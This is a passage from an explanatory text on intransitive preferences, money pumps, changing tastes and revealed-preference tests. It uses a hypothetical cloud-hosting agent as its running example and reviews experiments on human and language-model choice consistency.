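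| Pair | Lead with the new plan listed first | Lead with the current plan listed first | Lead after averaging the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: A (current) or C (new) | C by $23 | A by $27 | A by $2 |
| February: C (current) or B (new) | B by $26 | C by $24 | B by $1 |
| March: B (current) or A (new) | A by $26 | B by $24 | A by $1 |

When the order is reversed, the cycle runs the other way. The average valuations give the agent's true ranking and show that no switch was worth $20. An agent that can't state its valuations could count how often it takes each plan in each order. If it always takes whichever plan comes first, it can't tell from its choices which plan it prefers.

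### Lotteries that change with their rivals

A comparison can itself change how attractive an option seems. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe a fund manager who rewards a broker for picking whichever portfolio earns more over the year. The results of the three portfolios are independent:

| Portfolio | Possible results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | $4 million (chance 2/3) or $1 million (1/3) | $3 million |
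| B | $3 million for certain | $3 million |
| C | $5 million (1/3) or $2 million (2/3) | $3 million |

A beats B with probability 2/3, and B beats C with probability 2/3. But C beats A with probability 5/9, because C wins whenever it pays $5 million and when it pays $2 million and A pays $1 million. A broker who always picks the option more likely to win therefore chooses in a cycle, picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. The mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybula described this paradox in 1959.

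Butler and Pogrebna used it to design 11 sets of three lotteries for the experiment that Birnbaum later reanalyzed. In the set that produced the most cycles, each lottery had three equally likely prizes. X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. Participants chose between each pair twice, and 59 percent chose in a cycle the first time and 60 percent the second. About 26 percent showed the same cycle both times. In another set, only 8 percent chose in a cycle the first time and 4 percent the second.

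Random error is unlikely to explain the highest rates of cyclic choice. Butler and Pogrebna calculate that, under a standard model of errors, people who have one ranking and make random errors should choose in a cycle at most 25 percent of the time. If mistakes fell mainly on the pair that closes the loop, the rate could reach 50 percent, still too low to explain the highest rates. For people who switch at random between rankings, the limit is 29.6 percent for a cycle in one direction, or a third for both directions combined.

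Choosing the lottery more likely to beat the other doesn't explain most of these cycles either. That rule favors X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, but the most common pattern in this set was the opposite cycle. Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox to find lotteries that people rank in cycles, but most people who did so apparently compared them in some other way. Butler and Pogrebna suggest that people often judge an option by comparing its features with those of the alternative, rather than by giving it a fixed value.

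Fixing the order, labels and wording would not remove such a cycle, because the agent must still compare X with Y in one choice and with Z in another. The alternative is legitimately part of the outcome if it affects what the chooser will receive. The broker is rewarded for beating the other portfolio, so changing that portfolio changes what he can win. A participant who chooses X, however, will get £15 or £3 whichever lottery he rejected. He could still say that he would regret missing £27, but then he should be willing to pay not to learn what the rejected lottery paid.

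### An explanation that fits almost everything

An agent might try to estimate the effect of context from its record and remove it. Seror (2024), in *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases*, did this with choices from a portfolio experiment and with the supermarket purchases in which Echenique, Lee and Shum had found cycles. He modeled inattention, where people start from a simple default and adjust only partway toward what is in front of them, and salience, where whatever stands out from the default draws too much of their attention. Allowing for one or the other explained more than 99 percent of the violations of rationality for every person in both datasets.

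The figure is less impressive than it sounds because Seror estimated each person's bias by finding the strength that made their corrected choices as consistent as possible, using measures such as Afriat's index. He then counted the inconsistencies that had disappeared. We should expect this procedure to remove many inconsistencies whether or not the person was really inattentive.

The result would be artificial if the correction had changed the budgets so much that hardly any choices could violate GARP. Seror checked for this and found that random choices would violate GARP about as often with the corrected budgets as with the original ones. A stricter test would be to fit a new bias to each set of random choices and see how many sets also became consistent. Another would be to estimate the bias from half of a person's choices and use it to predict the rest.

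The method doesn't make every bias fit the data. Seror also tried left-digit bias, the tendency to read $4.99 as much less than $5, and found that it might not explain all the shoppers' inconsistencies. For most people, salience fitted better than inattention. These comparisons give some evidence about which biases are plausible. But the supermarket cycles were small, and unrecorded coupons could also have produced them.

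The agent's conclusions about its preferences also depend on what it attributes to context. In the portfolio data, women and older people appeared more averse to risk, but most of that difference disappeared after Seror removed the estimated biases. An agent that corrected its record in this way could remove a cycle and, without noticing, replace its own attitude to risk with one the correction produced.

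### Consistent about money, inconsistent about labels

Features that have nothing to do with the options can strongly affect language models' choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a measure of risk. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, as in the hosting example. All 12 models favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both, and most of them rarely chose in cycles.

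The same models did badly when Buchanan and Foster gave two identical portfolios different labels, or added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. In this selection of their results, 1 is a perfect score:

| Model | No cycles | Identical portfolios treated alike | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
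| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

A model that always picks the same label for two identical portfolios scores 0 in the second column of scores, and one that picks each label half the time scores 1. In the last column, a model would score 0.122 if the extra portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. These odds can change a lot without changing which portfolio the model usually picks.

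Buchanan and Foster consider the label bias harmless when the portfolios are identical, since the investor gets the same thing either way. The bias could matter when two options are only nearly equal, because the order can decide which one the model takes. The low rate of cycles also comes from averaging the two orders. An agent that sees each offer once, in an order the seller chose, does not get that correction and may choose in cycles more often.

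The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and none was a reasoning model. An agent that deliberates might be less sensitive to labels. Training can also help. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a particular attitude to risk, its score for identical portfolios rose to about 0.99. Its score with a third option rose to 0.948 for one target attitude but fell to 0.800 for another.

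### When someone else controls the context

An agent that finds that context caused a cycle can still lose money if a trader can change the context. The hosting agent has a consistent underlying ranking, but a provider that always lists the new plan first can collect $60 from it every three months. The provider may not know about the bias, since sellers have ordinary reasons to list the plan they are promoting first.

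The agent can guard against this by comparing the two plans in both orders before it pays for a switch, and switching only if the new plan leads by more than $20 each time. In the example, it would refuse all three switches and keep plan A.

Maurice has a harder problem because he does care about the context. Suppose he is at home and a friend offers to take him to the mountains for a small fee. Staying would now be cowardly, so he pays. The friend then offers him Rome instead for another fee, and he accepts because the mountains frighten him. Finally, when the mountains are no longer on offer, he pays the friend a third fee to stay at home. He is back where he began, although his preferences are transitive when fully described.

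Maurice agreed to all three payments but not to receiving the first invitation, which made staying at home worse for him before he had paid anything. The friend can repeat this as long as he can keep making and withdrawing invitations. Maurice could stop him without changing his own preferences by asking him not to mention mountains again, unless Maurice thinks that asking would also be cowardly.

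## Telling changed tastes from cyclic preferences

Maurice paid three times because each invitation changed what staying at home meant to him. Tastes can also change while the options and the context stay the same. Suppose an agent chooses A over B in January, B over C in March and C over A in May. If its preferences were the same throughout, they were cyclic. But it may have ranked A above B above C through March and then come to like C best. Or it may have preferred A to B in January and ranked B above C above A from March on. In both cases, its preferences were consistent at every moment.

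The hosting agent's record is just as ambiguous. The same three switches could come from an agent that liked plan B best, paid $40 to reach it through plan C, and then came to prefer plan A.

### Which choices to repeat

In May, right after choosing C over A, the agent should choose again between A and B and between B and C. If it still takes A over B and B over C, it has made all three choices in the cycle in one day. If its tastes have changed, at least one choice will be different. It needs both repeats, because an agent that now ranks C above A above B would still choose A over B, and only the choice between B and C would reveal the change.

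The repeats should be close together, because a delay gives tastes time to change again. Repeats of different pairs should also be interleaved. Suppose the agent picks A over B ten times in the morning, B over C ten times at noon, and C over A ten times in the evening. A single change of taste in the afternoon could explain all 30 answers. If the agent instead faces all three pairs in each of ten rounds, one change can't explain a cycle that appears in every round. Shuffling the order within each round makes it unlikely that the agent's tastes change in step with the questions.

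### Counting periods

An agent that has only an old record can ask how many changes of taste it would take to excuse it:

1. Start a period with the oldest choice.
2. Add the following choices in order of date, as long as they form no cycle with the choices already in the period.
3. When the next choice would close a cycle, start a new period with that choice.
4. At the end of the record, count the periods.

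Reversing an earlier choice between the same two options also closes a cycle, with only two options in it.

Suppose the agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and makes these three choices in the same order ten times. If changing tastes explain the pattern, each period of stable tastes can cover at most two choices, because any three consecutive choices form a cycle. Explaining all 30 choices this way therefore takes at least 15 periods, or 14 changes of taste.

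No other division of the record has fewer periods, because ending a period early only makes the next one start earlier. A period that starts earlier can't end later, since it includes more choices that must be consistent with each other.

The procedure puts each change in tastes as late as possible. Reading the record backward gives the same number of periods but puts each change as early as possible. For the three choices in January, March and May, the change falls after March when the record is read forward and before March when it is read backward. The agent can then search the months from January to May for a reason for the change.

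The count is a minimum, since some changes in taste can't be detected from choices. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) describes consumers who always give extra weight to the current period, so their tastes change as time passes. If their utility is logarithmic, their spending is exactly what one unchanging utility function would produce.

### How many changes are too many

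Assuming 14 changes of taste explains nothing about a record of 30 choices, because 14 changes would be enough whatever the agent chose. When the questions rotate through three pairs, two neighboring choices can never form a cycle, so any 30 choices can be divided into 15 or fewer periods of stable tastes. An agent that chose by coin flip would need about nine periods on average. The cyclic agent needs all 15, although it never changed its answer to a question.

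One way to penalize changes is to count the yes-or-no answers needed to write an account down. Listing 30 choices between two options takes 30 answers, so a useful account should take fewer. Identifying one of the six rankings of A, B and C takes three answers. Each change adds eight more, five to locate it among the 29 gaps between choices and three to identify the new ranking. An account with three changes takes 27 answers, but one with four takes 35, more than listing the choices. An account with fourteen changes takes 115, while the cyclic account takes three, one for each pair of options.

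Random errors also inflate the count of periods. In an otherwise steady record, one mistake usually adds two periods, because one starts with the mistake and another starts when the agent returns to its usual choice. The agent should therefore be able to set a choice aside as a mistake. Identifying which of the 30 choices was the mistake takes five answers, far fewer than the 16 needed for two changes of taste.

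With purchases, the agent can set the penalty in money. In *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, Dean and Martin (2011) remove all cycles from a record by ignoring the revealed preferences with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for ignoring a revealed preference is the difference in price between the bundle the household bought and the one it passed up. For 977 households in the Denver area, the average penalty over two years was 0.16 percent of spending. Households that chose at random from the same budgets would have averaged 0.45 percent, so the real households were only moderately more consistent than chance.

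When Dean and Martin pooled the purchases of 30 households as if one shopper had made them all, the cost rose to about 12 percent, compared with an average of about 8 percent for pools of shoppers who chose at random. Someone whose tastes keep changing resembles the pool of households, and can look less consistent than someone who chooses at random.

### What else could have changed

A different answer to the same question doesn't have to mean a different taste. The fields of the choice record help to separate the possibilities:

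| What changed | Example | Where the record shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The agent learns that plan A sometimes loses data, and switches to B. | Information held at the time |
| Satiation | The agent buys storage until it has plenty, then prefers computing. | Holdings before and after |
| Habit | The agent has run plan A for two years and now finds other plans awkward. | Dates and holdings in earlier entries |
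| Circumstances | The company's traffic triples, so speed matters more. | Context |
| Taste | The agent cares less about support than it used to, and nothing above has changed. | Only the date differs |

To check whether new information changed its choice, the agent can ask what it would choose now if it knew only what it knew then. If it would make its old choice, its taste is the same and its beliefs have changed, as when betting prices move with the evidence. The agent can also test for satiation and habit. If it has had enough storage, it should want more when storage runs low, and a habit should weaken when it stops using the plan.

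The agent infers a change in taste by ruling out the other four explanations, so an agent that keeps poor records will seem to have fickle tastes. A real change should also last long enough to predict some later choices. If the agent claims it now prefers C to A, it should keep choosing C over A.

### The smallest change that explains spending

An agent that buys different quantities at different prices can also ask how large a change of taste it needs to assume. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, let the value of one good change over time and keep all other preferences fixed:

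utility in period *t* = *v*(*q*) + αₜ × quantity of that good

Here *v*(*q*) is the stable part of the utility from a bundle *q*, and αₜ is the change in taste for the good from the starting period to period *t*. When αₜ is negative, the buyer acts as if the good were taxed, with each unit costing −αₜ/λₜ more than its actual price. As in Afriat's inequalities, λₜ is the utility of an extra dollar.

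In the second month, computing cost $1 per unit and storage $2, and the hosting agent bought (2, 4) for $10 when it could have bought (4, 2) for $8. This conflicts with its choice the month before, when it preferred (4, 2) to (2, 4). Suppose it had since come to like computing less and acted as if each unit cost $2. Both bundles would then have seemed to cost $12. If computing had seemed to cost more than $2 per unit, (4, 2) would have seemed the more expensive bundle, and the two choices would not conflict. So the smallest change in taste that explains both choices is a fall of just over $1 in what the agent would pay for a unit of computing.

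Adams and colleagues prove that if the quantity of one good is different in every period, changes in the taste for that good alone can explain any record of prices and purchases, so an agent learns very little by finding such an explanation. Adams and colleagues look for the smallest taste changes that fit the record, measured by the sum of their squares, and apply the method to a good for which there was other evidence of a change in taste.

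The relative price of tobacco in the United Kingdom rose considerably between 1980 and 2000, but price alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any of the groups that Adams and colleagues studied. Among light and moderate smokers, people who had stayed in school past the minimum age turned away from tobacco significantly more than those who had not. Among heavy smokers, the difference was not significant.

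Some of this change may come from new information rather than new tastes. In a 1996 survey, 83 percent of more educated respondents and 72 percent of less educated ones knew that smoking causes heart disease. Both figures were much lower in 1984. Adams and colleagues consider this evidence suggestive but did not test the explanation. They used data from every second year to reduce the influence of habit. Because their data covered different households each time, they also had to assume that people kept their rank among smokers. An agent with a record of its own choices does not need that assumption.

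### Asking again four weeks later

Some changes of mind come from a fixed attitude to delay. Suppose a student prefers $100 today to $105 next week, but prefers $105 in five weeks to $100 in four. Four weeks later, she takes the $100. She has reversed her choice because she is willing to give up $5 to avoid a week's wait only when she can have the money immediately.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates this kind of reversal from a change in preferences. He asked economics students at the University of British Columbia how large a later payment would have to be before they would wait an extra week for it:

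| When he asked | Earlier payment | Later payment | Smallest later payment the student accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 today | In one week | *x*₁ |
| Today | $100 in four weeks | In five weeks | *x*₂ |
| Four weeks later | $100 that day | One week after that | *x*₃ |

Preferences are stationary if *x*₁ = *x*₂, so that moving both payments into the future makes no difference. They are time invariant if *x*₁ = *x*₃, so that the student answers the same question the same way on both dates. They are time consistent if *x*₂ = *x*₃, so that she sticks to her earlier choice. Any two of these equalities imply the third. The impatient student is time invariant but not stationary, so she can't be time consistent.

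Of 117 students in the main experiment, 56 were time consistent. Of the other 61, only 12 were time invariant, so a fixed attitude to delay could explain only those 12 students' reversals. The remaining 49 answered the same question differently four weeks later. Of these, 25 had stationary preferences on the first day, so an experiment that ended that day would not have shown that they would change their minds.

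Their tastes may not have changed. Twenty-five students always took the immediate $100 on at least one of the two dates, which suggests they needed cash, and only four of them were time invariant. Some of the remaining differences may be noise, since each student answered each list of questions only once. When Halevy treats answers a dollar apart as equal, the share of time-consistent students rises from 48 to almost 60 percent.

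To make Halevy's comparisons, an agent has to record both when it made each choice and when each option would arrive. Otherwise it can't tell whether its attitude to waiting changed or it applied the same attitude to a different delay.

### Drifting over thirty sessions

Longer experiments can show preferences changing gradually. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) had students choose between gambles in 30 online sessions, with every question appearing twice per session in shuffled order. He excluded two students who had answered almost at random and analyzed the other 22 with the true-and-error model, which treats different answers to the same question within a session as mistakes. Fourteen of the 22 showed evidence that their true preferences changed, and seven had significant cycles at least part of the time.

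On average, students reversed 13.5 percent of their answers within a session and 18.1 percent between sessions. Of the 22 students, 21 reversed their answers more often when the sessions were further apart.

Participant S20's answers were mixed for the first 21 sessions. In the last eight, S20 chose in the same cycle every time, in all four sets of gambles. Changing tastes alone could explain this only if S20's preferences changed within every one of those eight sessions, which lasted about four minutes each. It is more plausible that S20's tastes changed once and became cyclic. The cycle did not show in the overall choice frequencies, which satisfied the triangle inequality in all four sets.

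*Note on Birnbaum and Wan 2020* describes 59 simulated data sets built to check what happens if preferences change within a session. According to Birnbaum, the true-and-error model still distinguished transitive from cyclic preferences.

Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, model this kind of drift. A person's true preferences depend on underlying parameters, such as how money translates into utility, and these parameters vary randomly over time. Random errors then affect the answers. In a version that Birnbaum describes, each parameter changes between sessions as follows:

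new value = *w* × old value + (1 − *w*) × random value

If *w* is 1, the parameter never changes, and if *w* is 0, the person draws a new value for every session. When *w* is close to 1, preferences drift slowly, so answers from neighboring sessions tend to agree.

An agent can use the dates in its record to look for the same pattern. The table compares three agents that choose between A, B and C. The last two use the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often.

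| Agent | Reverses its answer within an episode | Reverses its answer months later | Chooses in a cycle within an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences, 10% errors | 18% | 18% | 73% |
| New ranking before every choice, no errors | 44% | 44% | 33% |
| Keeps a ranking for weeks, 10% errors | 18% | 46% | 9% |

Unlike an agent with cyclic preferences, an agent whose tastes change slowly reverses its choices more often after a long gap than after a short one. Its choices within one episode also rarely form a cycle, although a record combining choices from different months could contain many cycles.

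Birnbaum's sessions all took place within two hours, so people's tastes may not have changed in the ordinary sense. He suggests that the design may have led some people to construct their preferences. S20 may have settled on a rule for an unfamiliar task, such as choosing the gamble that pays more for two of the three colors.

### Paying for every change of mind

A trader can exploit an agent whose tastes really change. Suppose the hosting agent has $500 and a reservation for plan A next year. It prefers plan B in odd months and plan A in even months. The provider charges $20 to change the reservation. The agent changes to B in January, back to A in February, and so on. After the December change, it has the same reservation it started with and $260, having spent $240 on twelve changes.

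The period-counting procedure gives 12 periods for these 12 choices, but the penalty for many changes should not apply. One short rule, B in odd months and A in even months, describes all the choices and predicts the next one, and the provider can use that rule too.

The agent never used the plans it got from its first 11 changes, because a reservation provides nothing until the year begins. If it had already been using the plans, the switches might have been worth the money, since $20 would have bought a month of the plan it liked better. People pay to change between summer and winter tires for a similar reason.

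Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, describes two strategies for someone who foresees such changes. One is precommitment, removing or penalizing some of one's future options. Strotz had his own university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The hosting agent could similarly ask for a reservation that nobody can change.

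The other strategy is consistent planning, or choosing the best plan among those the agent will carry out. The agent knows that in December it will want A and will pay for it if necessary. Earlier changes can't affect which plan it ends up with, so it should refuse them all and keep its $500.

In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond used the example of a potential addict to show the difference foresight makes. The man would most like to try a drug and then stop, and his second choice is never to start. But once he starts, he will prefer to continue. A naive chooser starts and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated one predicts this and abstains. The naive chooser's record contains a broken plan, but the sophisticated chooser's contains only abstinence, so it shows neither what he most wanted nor the change in preference he avoided.

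Selden and Wei note that changing tastes generally leave a consumer open to a money pump. They also report a proof by David Laibson and Leeat Yariv that markets can prevent this when people know all prices in advance, the prices stay fixed, and consumption in each period contributes separately to utility. Without that separability, foresight can cause a loss. In one of Laibson and Yariv's examples, a consumer at first cares only about consumption in the last of three periods. She foresees that the more money she has later, the less she will save for that last period, so she does best by throwing some money away beforehand.

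Whether the hosting agent's $240 is a loss depends on whose preferences count. Strotz calls a person over time "an infinity of individuals." If the agent is a different individual each month, then each one paid for what it wanted. The January agent preferred B and had no control over what the February agent chose. Similarly, two neighbors who keep repainting a shared fence in their own favorite colors waste money, but neither has inconsistent preferences.

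But the agents in this example agree about the result. In every month, the agent would rather have plan A and $500 than plan A and $260. All 12 would have accepted a ban on changing the reservation, even the six that preferred B, because B wouldn't have lasted anyway. So we can call the $240 a loss without weighing one month's preferences against another's.

If the provider had made only the January offer, the agent would have ended the year with B and $480. That is an improvement by its odd-month preferences and a loss by its even-month preferences, and the agent can't tell from the record which to trust. Strotz compares the problem to a family in which the oldest living brother controls the income from an estate, and each year he dies and the next oldest takes over. Each brother divides the money by his own preferences, so the plan changes every time.

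Strotz tentatively suggests trusting people to divide their money among future years that are at least a couple of years away, because nobody is then choosing an immediate pleasure that leaves a later self worse off. This helps with impatience but not with the hosting agent's alternating tastes, because in January the agent would choose B for any future year, and in February it would choose A.

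## Testing on purpose when the record is thin

By the end of February the hosting agent had chosen plan C over A and plan B over C, and those two choices alone cannot form a cycle. A month later it chose A over B, which put it back on its first plan with $60 less. It may have preferred A to B all along, but nobody had offered it that choice until then.

### Records that could not have failed

Before an agent relies on a clean record, it should ask how likely an inconsistent agent would have been to leave the same record. Economists usually estimate this by imagining someone who chooses at random. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this idea to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers picking random points on their budget lines. In 1987 Stephen Bronars used such consumers to measure a test's power, the chance that random choices would fail it.

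For choices between two options, power depends on which pairs have come up. The hosting agent's February record had a power of zero. So does a record of nine choices that link ten plans in a chain, because no choice leads from the end of the chain back to the start. If an agent has faced every pair once, the power rises quickly with the number of options:

| Options | Pairs | Chance that random choices form a cycle |
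|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 63% |
| 5 | 10 | 88% |
| 6 | 15 | 98% |

For purchases, the test's power depends on how the budgets overlap. Suppose the hosting agent buys computing and storage at prices (2, 1) in two months, and spends $10 in the first month and $20 in the second. The bundle it buys in the second month would also have cost $20 in the first, when it spent only $10. Its first purchase therefore can't reveal that it prefers the first bundle to the second, and the record will satisfy GARP even if the agent picks its bundles at random.

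In the earlier example, where the agent spent $10 at prices (2, 1) and $10 at prices (1, 2), a violation occurs only if the agent buys more computing than storage when computing is expensive, and more storage than computing when storage is expensive. A random buyer does each of these a third of the time, so the test's power is one in nine, or 11 percent. With five purchases at each set of prices, the power rises to 75 percent.

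Adding goods makes the test weaker. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two budgets in which random choices pass GARP 82 percent of the time with two goods and 95 percent with three. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases and prices that keep varying enough, the share of possible choices that pass approaches 100 percent exponentially fast as goods are added. In any cycle, the buyer must at least once have chosen a bundle that was affordable on another occasion when goods cost more on average, relative to the budget. That requires spending heavily on the goods that cost less on that other occasion, relative to the budget, which someone who spreads money at random over hundreds of goods almost never does.

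Two tests in one experiment can also differ greatly in power. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) examines whether people consider several decisions together or one at a time. Random choices would pass one of its tests for considering decisions together 42.7 percent of the time, but would pass a combined test for considering them one at a time only 0.05 percent of the time. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares shoppers who faced different budgets by taking each shopper's Afriat index and subtracting the score that random choices would get on the same budgets. An agent could do the same with its own record.

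A test with high power against random choices can still miss a particular flaw. An agent that ranks 97 plans consistently but has a cycle among three others can pass a demanding test if the test leaves out one of those three.

### Choices that would close a chain

An agent that can't wait for the missing choices to come up can pose them to itself as hypothetical questions. The most useful questions compare the two ends of a chain. If the agent has chosen A over B, B over C, and so on down to H, it should ask whether it would choose A over H. Participant 27 in the response-time study, for example, usually gave up $25 for slightly better odds when comparing neighboring lotteries, but usually took the larger prize when comparing the two ends. Repeating the comparisons between neighbors would not reveal such a cycle.

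If the agent picks H over A, it has a cycle of eight options. It can shorten the cycle by choosing between two options on opposite sides. Whichever it picks, that choice and one half of the original cycle form a cycle of five. At most two more choices like this reduce it to a cycle of three, which is easier to think about and to repeat.

If the agent prefers A to H, that rules out only that loop. Eight options make 28 pairs, and the agent has now faced eight of them. It can rank the remaining 20 by how harmful a mistake would be or how likely a seller is to offer that trade.

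Each new choice needs the same precautions as the old ones. The agent should make it several times, with the options presented in both orders. It should also repeat the other choices in the loop during the same period, in case its tastes have changed.

### Adding something to an option

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, use a test in which the agent doesn't need to find a third option, because it can make one. If it prefers A to B, then it should also prefer A+ to B, where A+ is A with more of what makes it attractive. An agent that picks B over A+ has a cycle:

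A+ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ A+

Suppose the hosting agent prefers plan A to plan B, and the provider adds free storage to A to make plan A+. If the agent then chooses B over A+, a trader can charge it to move from A+ to B, from B to A, and from A back to A+.

The agent should first check that it prefers A+ to A. An addition doesn't always make an option better. For example, an unexpected gift of storage might suggest that the provider is losing customers. The agent must also prefer A to B. If it picks A only because it can't decide between two very different options, a small addition may not settle the choice, and picking B over A+ next time doesn't reveal a cycle.

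The hosting agent would pass the improved-option test every time, although its preferences are cyclic. It prefers whichever plan is better on at least two of three criteria, and extra storage can't make plan A worse on speed or support. The test detects agents whose judgment of an option changes with how the option is described or what it is compared with. To detect cycles produced by a fixed rule, the agent still has to compare the last option in the chain with the first.

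### Answers that cost nothing

An agent that questions itself has nothing at stake in its answers, so it may not choose as it would in a real trade. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that preference reversals persisted with real payoffs, but that doesn't show that an agent's hypothetical answers predict its purchases. A language model may not even treat the question as a choice. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) prints the reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-4B, that had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. The model wrote that it could not receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent," and then chose the $30.

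The agent can check its hypothetical answers by including some pairs it has already chosen between with real money at stake. If it errs one time in ten, errors alone will make it contradict 18 percent of its earlier choices, so only a clearly higher rate suggests that it answers differently when nothing is at stake. It can also put money at stake in the test by committing to carry out one of its answers, drawn at random. With 20 questions about $20 switches, any answer might cost it $20, but the whole test can't cost more.

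Answering one question can also change the answer to the next. Goldstein points out in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a language model can make its answers consistent if it sees the earlier ones in the same conversation. For example, after choosing A over B and B over C, it can choose A over C to match. Passing a test this way would not protect it from traders who arrive in separate episodes, where it can't see its earlier choices.

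The agent should answer each question in a new episode, without access to its other answers. It can then answer the same questions again in one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. If its choices form a cycle only when it can't see them, showing it its past choices before each trade might be enough to stop a money pump.

### Tests without an answer key

Checking whether choices are consistent doesn't require knowing which choices are right. Andrews proposes evaluating language models this way, using representation theorems. These theorems, including Afriat's, state that some objective, such as a utility function, explains an agent's choices if and only if the choices satisfy certain conditions. A tester can invent budget problems, collect the model's answers and compute how far they depart from GARP, without human ratings or known outcomes. A developer could also penalize these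 departures in training.

Under such a theorem, a model that violates the conditions has no objective of the specified kind, and a model that satisfies them has passed every test of that kind of rationality that its answers allow. But the guarantee covers only the answers collected. If the budgets don't overlap, any set of answers passes, because it can be explained by some utility function.

Andrews discusses three theorems. One concerns probabilities that a bookmaker could exploit, one is Afriat's, and the third, which Echenique and Saito proved in 2015, covers beliefs and preferences together. It can find inconsistencies that GARP misses. Suppose an agent buys claims that pay $3 if it rains tomorrow and others that pay $3 if it stays dry:

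| | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Budget | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | $2 | $1 | $10 | 4 rain, 2 dry |
| Second round | $1 | $2 | $20 | 6 rain, 7 dry |

These purchases satisfy GARP because the second bundle would have cost $19 in the first round, when the agent had only $10. But in the first round, the agent bought more rain claims although they cost twice as much. Unless the agent enjoys risk, that purchase makes sense only if it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second makes sense only if it thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. Andrews found no study that applied this kind of test to language models.

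Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, since a biologist and an economist might reasonably choose differently. Within a batch, the tester can describe the same problem in several ways and count any disagreement as a violation. A second model could invent problems based on the first model's past failures, which would help find flaws that random problems miss. He also expects GARP to be more demanding in richer settings than the two-good problems used so far. If Crawford and Tian are right, the tester should add budgets rather than goods, because more goods would weaken the test.

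Consistency doesn't make an agent's aims good. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every condition and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. For example, an agent that reliably prefers to cheat its customers can't be exploited by a money pump on that account. The conditions are also open to dispute, since the joint theorem rules out a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which some people consider sensible.

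### From GPT-3.5 to reasoning models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the early study whose high scores Andrews cites. GPT-3.5 divided 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. In the four versions of the task, the goods were risky assets, payments now or in a month, payments to itself or a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times, and the model satisfied GARP perfectly in 81 to 95 of those runs. The test had high power, since 99.9 percent of simulated random buyers failed it. The 347 people in a parallel experiment scored slightly lower on average than the model.

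The model's consistency depended on the format. When the researchers changed "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit," or offered 11 bundles instead of a free division, the average Afriat index fell:

| | Original format | Prices reworded | 11 bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

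People also became less consistent, but the drop was smaller. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar format the model may have defaulted to phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split."

Two years later, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made a larger claim in *Utility Engineering*. In the study, as Ajayi and colleagues describe it, models chose between statements about the world, and their preferences were stable, mostly transitive and well described by a utility function. Larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues took as evidence that values emerge with scale.

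In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten Llama models on gambles that psychologists had used to look for cyclic preferences in people. One set ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The models made 60,000 choices, each without memory of the others. The researchers ran 600 tests, checking the choice frequencies against weak stochastic transitivity and against a mixture of rankings. They found substantial evidence of a violation in 11 tests, only one of which concerned weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 violations came from models fine-tuned for conversation or instructions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

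Tak and colleagues tested four conditions that together imply expected utility. They checked whether models gave the same answer when the order of the options was swapped, whether their choices were transitive, whether they switched only once between a sure sum and a gamble as the odds improved, and whether adding the same chance of a third prize to two gambles left the preference unchanged. Models complied more when they reasoned before answering. But for the last two conditions, the instructions told the models to maximize their money, so those scores partly measure how well a model calculates toward an assigned goal.

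### One hundred ladders

Ajayi and colleagues asked whether the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues had found would hold if the options changed slightly. They took statements from that study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each, forming a ladder from worst to best. In *Incoherent Values?*, the MINT lab's summary of the study, one ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the most intense happiness a person has ever felt. People revised the ladders, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked that each step was an improvement, which left 100 ladders.

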